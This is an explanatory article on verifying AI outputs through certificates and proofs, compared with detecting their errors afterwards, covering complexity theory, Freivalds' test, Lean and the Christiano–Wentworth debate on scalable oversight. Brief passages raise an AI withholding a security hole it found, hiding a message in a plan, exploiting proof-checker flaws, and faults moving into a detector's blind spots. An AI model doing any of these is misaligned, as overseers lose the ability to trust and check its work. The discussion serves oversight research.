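# Verifying AI outputs by design compared with detecting their errors afterwards

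## What is the difference between verifying an output and detecting errors in it?

Verification by design and error detection are two ways to keep an AI system's faulty or harmful outputs from reaching people who would act on them. Under verification by design, an output is accepted only if it comes with evidence that it meets a stated requirement, or the task is set up so that the system cannot produce a disallowed output. Under error detection, the system answers freely, and a detector then checks the finished answer for signs of a fault and lets it through if it finds none. The fault may be a mistake, such as a wrong sum, or something a malicious user wanted, such as instructions for a weapon.

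Both methods are older than AI, but cheap machine output makes the choice between them matter more. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which automation gets cheaper with computing power while the cost of checking depends on human time. In their model, the capacity to check eventually limits growth. This result is theoretical, but they also point out that people can check the output of the first widely adopted AI products (chat, images and short pieces of code) in seconds.

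### A trip on a budget

Suppose someone asks an AI system for four days in Lisbon, flights and hotel included, for at most €900. The producer is the system that writes the plan. The checker decides whether the plan goes ahead, and may be a program, another model or the traveller. The specification is a written statement of what makes a plan correct: the dates, the €900 ceiling, a room for every night, and no connecting flight that leaves before the previous one lands. A certificate is extra material that lets the checker confirm the plan without redoing the planning. Here it could be a list with a booking reference and a price for each flight and each night. The checker can quickly look up a dozen references and add the prices, even though the producer may have searched thousands of combinations to find the plan.

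Researchers test AI planners against specifications of this kind. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) uses TravelPlanner, a standard set of trip-planning tasks with 13 constraints. Eight are common sense, and five are hard requirements such as the budget. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint that applies to it, which a program can check mechanically. On requests with five or more active constraints, ReAct, a common method for running AI agents, passed 2.1% of the time, and the HiMAP-Travel system passed 36.8% of the time.

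The checker has to look up the prices itself, in records the producer cannot alter. Otherwise a list of invented prices that add up to €880 would pass. The checker also has to confirm that the certificate belongs to this trip. Real software has failed in this way. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes Sundance, a solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once) that ignored some commands in its input file without warning. It therefore solved a different problem and produced a valid proof for that one. A proof checker correctly accepted the proof, which left the original problem unsolved.

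A plan can also satisfy the whole specification and still be a bad trip, for example because nobody specified that the traveller cannot sleep above a nightclub. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) distinguishes how reliable a checker is relative to a formal statement from how faithfully that statement captures what people need. A checker cannot make the statement faithful to those needs. In the definitions that follow, "correct" and "faulty" mean correct and faulty according to the specification.

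### Three safeguards that people run together

One safeguard makes the bad output impossible to express. If the producer fills in a form whose hotel field offers only rooms that are free on the right nights for under €100, no choice can break the nightly limit. Engineers get the same effect in language models with constrained decoding. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. At each step, a monitor rules out every token after which no valid completion exists, and the model picks from the rest. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends this from grammar to the behaviour of programs by blocking C code that might divide by zero or follow a null pointer.

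A rule enforced on a model's output prevents only the errors that the rule covers. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five small models 14 tasks that called for output in a fixed format. Four of the five broke the format on one to three tasks without constraints, and none did with them. The constraints also improved some of the content. Two models that had been writing the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers went from no marks to full marks on that task. But another task required both a web search and an email, and the smallest model issued only the search, with or without the constraint, because the format allowed a single call. A slightly larger model issued both calls but filled the body of the email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Fourteen hand-made tasks are too few to show how common such failures are, but the method allows them,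 since a rule that a price must be a number doesn't ensure that the price is correct.

A different safeguard lets the producer write anything but requires evidence with the output. Computer scientists call a program that works this way a certifying algorithm. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a program that receives an input x and returns an output y with a witness, or certificate, w. A checker reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes how the developers of a software library rebuilt its algorithms in this form from about 1995. An algorithm's mistake in that library goes unnoticed only if the checker also fails to catch the invalid certificate, and the checkers are short enough for a person to confirm by reading that they work. A machine-checked formal proof is also a certificate.

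Error detection makes no such demand on the AI producing the output. The AI writes an ordinary itinerary in prose, and a second model, a list of rules or a travel agent checks it for problems, such as a hotel that has closed or a total that looks too low. Filters that screen a chatbot's answers for dangerous content are also a form of detection. Detection is very convenient because it works on output for which nobody has written a specification.

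Real systems combine verification and error detection. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) have an agent state a condition before each action and then check the result against it, so that it finds an exceeded budget or a missing room at the step that caused the problem rather than after it has planned the whole trip. They report that 93.8% of their TravelPlanner plans met the hard constraints, 19.4 points above the best earlier system in their comparison. The guarantees that such a combined system can offer still depend on how it handles a plan when it has no more evidence to check it against.

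### Reject by default, accept by default

Suppose the Lisbon plan arrives with no booking references. A verifier will reject it because nothing supports it, even if the plan is good. An error detector will accept the same plan if it finds no fault in it.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build the stricter rule into a procedure for a person who questions a model about a claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence crosses a threshold set in advance. The person rejects it as soon as one check fails or the rounds run out. In the system of Maghera and colleagues, the solver sometimes returns neither yes nor no, and the operator chooses the default for those cases. The system can refuse the token, which preserves the guarantee but may block good code, or it can let the model continue in the hope that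 a later query will settle the matter.

The default also affects how quickly anyone notices a defect in the checker itself. If a bug makes a verifying checker too strict, it refuses good plans and people complain. If a detector lacks a rule it needs, bad plans go through, and nothing in ordinary use draws attention to them. Security engineers have long preferred to deny by default, partly for this reason. Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, objects that this preference rests on the assumption that refusal leaves everyone in a safe state. That is true when someone is planning a holiday, but a traveller stranded at midnight by a cancelled flight may be worse off with no plan than with one that runs €20 over budget.

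### A bound for every producer, or an average over a sample

The two central terms, soundness and completeness, come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies them to trained models. Below, x is the request, y is the output, w is the certificate the producer supplies (possibly over several rounds of questions), and C is the checker.

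Soundness limits false acceptance, the case in which the checker lets a faulty output through. For every producer, every x and every y that is faulty for x,

Pr[C accepts (x, y, w)] ≤ s.

The number s is the soundness error, and the probability covers any random choices the checker and the producer make. For a program that adds up prices from trustworthy records, s can be zero.

Completeness limits false rejection, the case in which the checker turns a correct output away. There is an honest producer such that, for every x and every correct y, with the certificates that this producer supplies,

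Pr[C accepts (x, y, w)] ≥ c.

Amit and colleagues use a definition in which c is 1. Zhang and colleagues allow c to be below 1 because their checker is a person who gets tired and misreads things, and their model may answer a fair question badly.

Soundness is a strong guarantee mainly because it applies to every producer, including careless ones and ones built by people who had the checker's source code. Amit and colleagues require the bound to hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

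A detector's hit rate is a number of another kind. Someone collects a sample of faulty outputs, runs the detector over them and counts:

h = Pr[detector flags y | y is faulty], for y drawn from the sample's distribution.

If the faulty outputs come from a different source, h may be different, and the old measurement won't show the change. Amit and colleagues illustrate the limits of an average with a student, Bob, who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob has read that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct. Statistical methods can put a firm bound on an average error rate, but Zhang and colleagues note that the bound covers new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the labelled sample.

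A checker can have a worst-case bound on its chance of catching an error without checking everything, provided that it makes the random choices itself. In Zhang and colleagues' running example, the output to be checked is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser breaks the claim into J requirements, such as "these two sessions share a speaker and do not overlap", draws one at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check finds one with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model answers, because the schedule was final before the draw. When J is large, passing one check is weak evidence that the schedule has no conflicts, but the bound still holds and requires no data about how often models make scheduling errors.

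Completeness concerns an ideal honest producer, and the model actually in use may fail to find a certificate that exists. Amit and colleagues therefore define a separate quantity, the share of requests on which a given model convinces the checker. Like a detector's hit rate, it is an average over a distribution. The certificate may also be too long to use. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that proving every true claim has a certificate does not prove that every true claim has a short one. The checker may also recognise the wrong kind of certificate. *TREK* (2026), another set of trip-planning tasks, includes 89 whose budget is below the lowest achievable cost. The right answer to those is that no plan exists, and a list of bookings cannot certify that. A checker built to read booking lists would be sound on these tasks but would reject every correct answer.

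### One thousand outputs

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 50 are faulty. A detector catches 90% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It therefore stops 45 faulty outputs, misses 5, and rejects 47 or 48 of the 950 good ones. About 908 outputs pass, and roughly 0.55% of those are faulty.

Now suppose there are still 50 faults, but more of them are of kinds the detector misses. This could happen because a new model makes different mistakes or because someone has learned what the detector misses. Catalini and colleagues warn of this problem when one AI checks another that has the same blind spots. If the detector catches half the faults, the other 25 pass and make up about 2.7% of the outputs that get through. The number of alarms would fall from about 93 to about 73, which the operator could easily mistake for an improvement.

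A checker that accepts only certified outputs and has a soundness error of zero never accepts a bad output, but if 40% of the good outputs lack a certificate, it rejects those too.

| | Faulty outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Total accepted | Faulty share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, faults like those in its test sample | 5 | about 48 | about 908 | about 0.55% |
| Detector, faults moved to its blind spots | 25 | about 48 | about 928 | about 2.7% |
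| Checker that requires a certificate | 0 | 380 | 570 | 0% |

The certificate rule in the bottom row still accepts no faulty outputs when the kind of fault changes, because its soundness doesn't depend on what the faults are like. However, it rejects 380 good outputs, eight times as many as the detector, and that number isn't guaranteed, so a harder batch of requests could raise it to 600. If accepting one faulty output does as much damage as losing F good ones, the certificate rule does less total damage than the detector in the top row when F exceeds about 67, and less than the detector in the middle row when F exceeds about 13. These thresholds treat every rejected output as a complete loss, although in practice the producer might try again or a person might review it.

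Soundness limits the chance that any one faulty output passes verification, but unless the soundness error is zero, any share of the outputs that pass can still be faulty. For example, if the soundness error is 1% and a producer gets all 1,000 of its outputs wrong, up to ten would pass on average, and all of those would be faulty.

### Unit tests

Unit testing, the safeguard most familiar to programmers, lies between verification and detection. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the required one. For that input it acts as a verifier, because it settles whether the result is correct, and code that fails is rejected. Code that passes is accepted without any check on the inputs nobody chose, so the tests verify only a sample of the requirements. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal bugs but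 can never show that none remain. This is a slight exaggeration, because a function with finitely many possible inputs can be tested on every one, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out.

Tests can leave much of a program's behaviour unchecked. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines AI-written repairs to real software that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of such problems. An auditor wrote new tests for each repair, counting a test only if the AI's repair failed it and the human reference repair passed. The new tests rejected 26.8% of the repairs. This method counts any departure from the reference as an error, so some of those repairs may differ from it only where the original bug report did not specify the behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar exercise in which stronger tests rejected 19.71% of repairs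 that had previously passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 such repairs by hand and attributed 47% to wrong logic and 35% to incomplete fixes that missed edge cases, both of which appear to be substantive faults.

Passing tests can still be good evidence that code is correct when the tests are good. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experienced Python programmers checked 100 repairs that had passed the tests, and their verdicts supported treating a pass as a reliable sign of correctness on that benchmark. Many of its problems come from programming contests, whose organisers write tests to eliminate wrong solutions.

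Checking a program for every input, rather than a sample, means replacing the tested examples with a statement about all inputs. *FVSpec* (2026) starts from property-based tests, which try a general rule on many generated inputs. It restates each rule as a theorem and asks an AI to prove or disprove it. A proof covers the inputs that no test reached, provided the theorem states the rule the programmer intended.

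## When is checking work easier than producing it?

Asking for a certificate makes sense only if a checker can confirm it with much less effort than redoing the task. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, makes this idea precise. Its results cover well-defined problems and worst cases, so they support fewer conclusions about AI systems than people sometimes draw. They do explain why evidence is easy to obtain for some claims but not for others.

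### Short certificates

Suppose a host wants to put 60 guests into three rooms so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a room. There are 3^60 ways to assign the guests to rooms, or about 4 × 10^28, and nobody knows a method that finds a valid arrangement quickly in every case. But checking a proposed arrangement takes at most 1,770 comparisons, one for each pair of guests.

Computer scientists put questions of this kind in a class named NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if there is a checker V such that, for every input x,

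the answer for x is yes ⇔ there is a certificate w of length at most p(|x|) such that V accepts (x, w).

Here |x| is the length of the input and p is a fixed polynomial, such as n². V must also run in time polynomial in |x|. In the example, x is the list of guests and quarrels, and w is the room plan. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some answers are harder to find than to check.

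The definition guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is yes. If the host claims that no room plan works, the claim covers all 4 × 10^28 plans, and a few failed attempts prove very little. No known form of certificate for such claims is always short, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The same difficulty affects many claims that something never happens. "No input makes this program reveal the password" is a statement about every input, so passing a set of tests does not establish it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard example from logic. Listing values that make a formula true is enough to show that it can be true. One can show that a formula is never true with a proof by resolution, a simple method of deduction, but that proof may be exponentially long.

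Some claims that no solution exists have short certificates. If a host has only two rooms and must separate guests who have quarrelled, three guests who have all quarrelled with one another are enough to prove that no plan works. If Ana goes upstairs, Ben has to go downstairs, and Cara then can't go in either room. Any ring of quarrels with an odd number of guests also rules out a plan, and whenever two rooms are not enough, the guest list contains such a ring. The host doesn't need to know that last fact to check a ring that someone points out. With three rooms, an odd ring no longer proves that no plan works, and no short certificate is known that covers every case. The evidence for a claim that something can never be done may therefore be long or hard to check, depending on the problem.

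### Certifying algorithms and program checkers

A certifying algorithm, which returns a certificate with each answer, can often produce the certificate with little extra computation. For the two-room problem, the usual method puts one guest upstairs, puts everyone who has quarrelled with that guest downstairs, and keeps alternating in this way. The certifying version also records whose quarrel put each guest in their room. If two guests in the same room turn out to have quarrelled, the program follows the records back from both of them until it reaches a guest they share. The two paths, joined by the quarrel between the two guests, form the odd ring.

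The developers of LEDA, a library of graph algorithms, adopted this approach after LEDA 2.0's test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines wrongly reported that some networks could not be. The published algorithm was correct, but LEDA's implementation was not. Users had accepted its answers partly because they knew the algorithm's reputation. In version 2.1, the developers corrected the program and made it supply certificates.

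McConnell and colleagues require the checker to be simple as well as fast, and a user must be able to see why a valid certificate proves the answer correct. For one LEDA problem, finding the largest possible set of pairs in a network, they count 280 lines of code in the program and 26 in the checker. Without the simplicity requirement, a program could output a full record of its computation as the certificate. Anyone could confirm that the record was accurate, but they would still have to prove the whole program correct to know that the answer was correct.

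*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes how to check whether a program P, which is supposed to compute a function f, gives the right answer on one input x. The checker uses random choices and may run P on other inputs. It must accept with high probability if P is correct on every input, and reject with high probability if P(x) is wrong. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept or reject.

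One example is the problem of deciding whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points. Suppose a program answers that they are different, meaning that no relabelling of one produces the other. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and asks the program whether the result matches G. If the networks are different, a correct program will answer yes when the coin chose G and no when it chose H. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which network was chosen, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. The chance that a wrong answer of "different" passes 20 rounds is below one in a million. Random questions can therefore support a claim that has no known short proof, an idea that interactive protocols such as debate develop further.

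Evidence that is easy to check may still be hard to produce. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems in which a remote computer runs a program and returns the result with a proof that it ran the program faithfully. In theory, a checker can reject nearly every false proof by reading a few randomly chosen places in it, provided the proof is suitably encoded. In practice, the survey found that the systems in 2022 could handle only fairly small computations, mainly because producing the proof took so much computing. Such a proof also doesn't show whether the program was the right one to run.

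### Freivalds' test

The clearest example of a check that takes little computation is a test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Given two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, the test checks whether a third table, C, is their product, without needing a certificate. The schoolbook method for computing AB takes about n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but none known gets down to n².

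1. Choose a column r of n entries, each 0 or 1, by flipping a fair coin for each entry.
2. Compute Br, then multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ anywhere. Otherwise accept it for this round.

The order of multiplication in step 2 reduces the work. A(Br) equals (AB)r, but the checker never computes AB. It multiplies a table by a column three times, using about n² multiplications each time, for a total of about 3n². For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

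If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose the producer supplies a C whose last entry is 13 instead of 12. If the coins give r = (0, 1), then Br = (0, 3), A(Br) = (6, 12) and Cr = (6, 13), so the checker rejects C. It also rejects C for r = (1, 1). For r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (4, 10), and for r = (0, 0), both are zero. The checker therefore misses the error for two of the four possible columns.

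No wrong C can do better than that. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that is not zero, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is

D_ij · r_j + (terms that do not involve r_j).

If all the other coin flips are held fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this sum by D_ij, which is not zero, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values of r_j. The checker therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2. McConnell and colleagues give the same argument for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, and it also holds for ordinary numbers as long as the computer does not round them. A correct C always passes. Ten independent rounds accept a wrong C with probability at most 1/1,024, and for n = 1,000 they still take about 33 times less computation than the schoolbook product.

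This bound holds for every producer, but only if the producer commits to C before the checker flips the coins. A producer who knew r in advance could add errors to C that cancel out in Cr. Casting out nines, an older arithmetic check that al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra, has the same weakness because it always compares remainders after division by 9. It accepts 12 × 34 = 480, although the answer is 408, because swapping two digits changes a number by a multiple of 9. McConnell and colleagues point out that dividing instead by a prime drawn at random from a large enough set makes the check reliable against any wrong product.

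Freivalds' test also confirms a claim about all n² entries of C, the kind of claim that seemed hard to check in the three-room problem. If C has a million entries and one is wrong, recomputing a random entry finds the error one time in a million, while one round of Freivalds' test finds it at least half the time. The test works because multiplication combines all the entries in a row into one sum. Essays and business plans have no comparable structure, so a reader who samples a few paragraphs has no similar assurance of catching an error.

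### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some properties of computer programs have no general checker, however much computation is available. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, provided some programs have it and others don't. No program can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

The proof shows that answering such a question would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the word "password". Take a program P and an input x, and write a new program that runs P on x, discards whatever P prints, and then prints "password". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. If one could, somebody could write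 a program that runs the solver on itself and then does the opposite of what the solver predicts.

The theorem still allows a checker that rejects programs it can't decide about. A crude checker for halting could accept only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves. Every program it accepted would halt, but it would reject most useful software. A better checker accepts any program that comes with a valid proof that it has the required property. In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, a computer runs a program from an untrusted source only if the program comes with a valid proof that it obeys a stated safety policy.

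McConnell and colleagues show that any deterministic program that works on all inputs can supply certificates with at most a constant-factor slowdown, provided that somebody has a formal proof of its correctness. The certificate consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run. They admit that this is impractical, since people turn to certificates mostly when they can't prove the whole program correct. Requiring proofs also means rejecting some good programs, however much effort goes into proving them. Under any consistent set of formal rules, some programs that never stop can't be proved never to stop. If all of them could be, running a program while searching through all proofs would solve the halting problem.

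### The case that evaluation is easier than generation

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about what this implies for supervising capable AI. If people can judge work they could not have done themselves, they can delegate that work to an AI and train it on their judgements. Leike (2024) argues in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that evaluation is easier than generation, including in alignment research. Human researchers can provide only as many good examples as they can produce, but if they only have to say which of an AI's results are good, they may be able to train a system that does better research than they do. They could also use AI assistants to help judge the results, and evaluating that help should be easier still.

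Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, relies more on ordinary experience than on complexity theory to argue that checking work is easier than producing it. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into committing it. People can tell whether software is useful to them without being able to write it. Since delegation works in these cases, he expects much delegation to AI to work too.

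Leike also reported an early experiment on the question at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues had people insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and trained a model to point them out. The trained model missed fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT did, although the test bugs came from the same source as the training bugs. The researchers then asked people to judge whether model-written solutions were correct without running the code. People who had the model's criticisms did better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". The models are now more than two years old, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

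An answer can be easier to check than to produce and still be too hard for a person to check. If a result took the equivalent of a thousand years of research and checking it takes 1% of that, the check would take ten years, which is too long for any one reviewer.

### Wentworth's objection

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that it is circular to use P and NP to support the intuition that verification is easier than generation. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so it can't show that verification is easier in general. Outside NP, verification can be harder than generation. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but impossible to build a checker that decides whether an arbitrary program halts.

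In this example, the producer may choose any halting program, even one that is a single line long, while the checker must handle every possible program. When a question has a single right answer, checking can't be much harder than solving, because the checker could ignore the certificate, solve the problem and compare. Checking can be much harder than producing only when a task has many acceptable outputs and the producer can pick one that is hard to judge. Requests to an AI system are often like this. Many different programs would meet a customer's order for billing software, and the customer has to judge whichever one arrives.

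Wentworth thinks verification gets hard mainly when somebody may be trying to defeat it, because the checker must then account for every possible input. In his view, secure software is easier to write than to verify. He also thinks Christiano's everyday examples make checking look easy partly because nobody expects perfection in them. If reviewers were put to death for missing an error, he suggests, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. He adds that people mostly outsource work they can check, so experience with outsourcing makes checking look easier than it generally is.

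Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That chance may deter a contractor who would lose future business, but it is not enough when one undetected failure does irreversible damage.

On software, he points out that finding a security hole may be very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, since somebody can demonstrate the attack. An AI could therefore search for holes and leave people to confirm them. A working attack is a short certificate that a hole exists. But a customer deciding whether to install the software wants to know that it has no holes, and confirming and repairing many of them doesn't establish that. When the reports stop, the software may be secure, or the AI may have missed a hole or withheld it. Searching for holes in this way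 is error detection, which by default accepts any output in which no error is found.

Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about how to read the evidence. Christiano looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking C programs that hide malicious behaviour, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. He asks for examples of flaws that remain hard to confirm even after someone points them out. Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they don't exist. Christiano answers that difficulty comes in degrees, and that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to notice, then ten hours, then a hundred. They can also try to write such flaws themselves. This would partly meet Wentworth's point, because whoever plants a flaw knows it is there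 even if no reviewer notices it, but it would only work for flaws that people can write.

### Refusing an answer and asking for another

Christiano's most important reply is that a checker doesn't have to judge every output. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics, he can reject it and ask for a simpler one.

Asking the producer for the missing evidence often works because the producer already has it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors may be extremely hard. The check becomes easy if the producer also supplies the factors, and a producer who made the number by multiplying two primes already knows them. Similarly, a programmer who writes a loop usually knows why it ends and can give the checker that reason.

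Refusing any work that can't be checked is useful only if there are good answers that the checker can check and the producer can find. A customer can refuse every program that arrives without a proof of security, but if nobody can write such a proof for the software the customer needs, the customer will have to refuse every version of it. Some requests have good answers that are still hard to check. For example, showing someone a long plan does not help them confirm that it contains no hidden message, because a plan without one includes no evidence that it is absent.

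The checker also has to recognize work it cannot judge. A program that checks formal proofs does this by rejecting any step that its rules do not allow. This is harder for people. A reviewer can send back a program that looks confusing, but will accept one that seems obviously safe and contains a trick. Christiano expects that somebody could point out the mistake in such a case. That helps only if somebody finds the trick before the program runs, and the reviewer's approval gives no sign that anyone needs to look for it.

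Time limits make checking harder. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that, given enough time, reviewers could understand almost any single action by an AI that isn't much smarter than people. But an AI takes many actions, so reviewers can spend only a small share of their time on each. If an hour is too short to check a change to a large program, the reviewer can reject the change, but only if they realise they needed more time.

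Asking again also gives a faulty producer more chances to get a wrong answer accepted. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of faulty answers, and the producer sends 50 faulty answers with independent chances of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Freivalds' test has the same problem, but running more rounds easily reduces it. With ten rounds per submission, the chance that at least one of 100 wrong tables passes is up to about 9%. With twenty rounds, it is below 0.01%. A second reading by the same human reviewer may help less, because the reviewer may well repeat the same mistake.

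### Arbitrary outputs and restricted outputs

Wentworth's formal argument is correct for checkers that must judge arbitrary outputs, but someone who sets a task can usually avoid the halting example by accepting only programs whose loops have a fixed limit. Such restrictions only partly resolve the dispute over secure software. The buyer can require a programming language that prevents certain kinds of attack, or a proof that the program obeys a particular policy, but must still trust that the policy covers the attacks that matter.

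Many websites impose such a restriction on their users. People can write harmless HTML, the code that browsers display as web pages, but it is hard to confirm that a stranger's HTML is harmless. These sites therefore accept only Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and bold text, and generate the HTML themselves. Users lose interactive charts and animations, which hardly matters in a comment section. Research plans are harder to restrict this way because nobody has yet designed a notation that allows good plans and excludes subtly bad ones. Until someone does, Christiano's advice to send back whatever is unclear relies on a reader who can tell when a plan only seems clear.

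## What does a machine-checked proof establish about an AI's answer?

Mathematical proofs, unlike research plans, can be written in a notation that a program can check. Proof assistants such as Lean do this checking, so people can accept a long AI-written proof without reading it. They still have to make sure that it proves the right statement and that the AI did not exploit a flaw in the software to get it accepted.

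### One lemma from request to acceptance

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where people post mathematical statements and AI agents submit proofs in Lean. The paper follows one lemma, a small theorem used to prove a larger one, from its wording in English to a finished proof.

The lemma concerns a network in which lines connect some pairs of points. A is a symmetric table of numbers with a row and a column for each point. Every entry is −1, 0 or 1, and the entry for two points is 0 if no line connects them. According to the lemma, some point has at least λ lines, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. (A number λ is an eigenvalue of A if Ax = λx for some column of numbers x that are not all zero.)

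A short argument proves it. Let v be the point at which x has its largest absolute value, and let d be the number of lines at v. Row v of the equation Ax = λx reads

λ · x_v = (sum of A_vu · x_u over all points u).

At most d terms in the sum are nonzero, and none is larger in absolute value than x_v. So λ is at most d, which proves the lemma.

Getting a computer to confirm this takes more steps:

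1. A person or an AI translates the lemma into a formal statement. On Prove2Me the statement ends in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
2. A person checks that the formal statement means the same as the lemma.
3. An AI writes a proof, and Lean expands it into a long series of elementary steps.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks those steps.
5. The platform checks that the AI has proved the posted statement, without placeholders or new axioms (assumptions that Lean accepts without proof).

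The kernel covers only step 4. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the sense that "whole number" is a type in programming, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel checks that the finished object has the right type, so it makes no difference how the AI found the proof. If the kernel is correct, its soundness error is zero no matter who or what produced the proof, but this guarantee applies only to the formal statement.

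Step 2 is harder than it looks. The Lean version of this lemma refers to the largest eigenvalue as the one at position 0 in a list. That eigenvalue is the largest only because Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, sorts the list in decreasing order. If Mathlib sorted it in increasing order, the same line would state a much weaker theorem that was still true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. The Lean version also drops the condition that a line from one point to another runs both ways. This is harmless because the argument above never uses that condition, but the kernel can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

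### From proof-carrying code to proof-carrying output

Proof-carrying code, the technique of running an untrusted program only if it comes with a proof of safety, originated in work on operating systems. In Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), the operating system publishes the safety policy in advance, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may use. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the computer receiving the program doesn't need cryptography or have to consult anyone else. The proof is about the program itself, so it doesn't matter who sent it. Finding the proof is the hard part, and the program's producer has to do it.

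A program can obey a safety policy and still compute the wrong answer. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) require a proof about each individual answer, an approach they call proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a rule φ that a program can evaluate. An answer y complies with the rule for a signed input x if φ(x, y) = 1, and the AI must return y with a proof that it complies.

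One of their three case studies is a tax calculation in the proof assistant Rocq. Suppose, as a simplification, that the rule taxes income above €10,000 at 20%. For a signed income of €45,000, the tax is 20% of €35,000, or €7,000. If the AI answers €6,500, it can't supply a valid proof. For a rule this simple, the checker could calculate the tax itself, so a proof saves effort only when the rule takes much longer to evaluate.

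Avni and colleagues also use the proof to establish who relied on what. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the time and the proof in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The user reveals the proof only if an auditor asks for it, and can't replace it with a better one after something goes wrong.

Avni and colleagues' method covers only rules that fit certain restricted kinds of logic, which excludes free-form prose. It also doesn't check whether the inputs are genuine or the published rule is right. An AI can therefore give a valid proof of a tax bill that is too low because the taxpayer hid a second job, or too high because the authority left a deduction out of the formal rule. The case studies show that such rules can work in practice, but getting an AI to produce the proofs reliably is still a proposal. They suggest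 that regulators publish small language models trained on examples of their own rules.

### Training a model to convince a fixed checker

Amit and colleagues train the model itself to answer a question and then prove to a checker that the answer is correct. They call the result a self-proving model. They fix the checker before training begins.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers, here −1 and 3, that satisfies

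(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. An answer of 12 fails because 12 does not divide 30. An answer of 3 divides both numbers, but it fails because the left side is a multiple of 6 for any pair of whole numbers and so can't equal 3. The soundness error is therefore zero.

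Amit and colleagues tried two kinds of training. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of an honest prover convincing the checker. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces the ones that the checker accepts. Amit and colleagues got their best result by adding intermediate working to the transcripts. The resulting model, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), convinced the checker on 96% of inputs.

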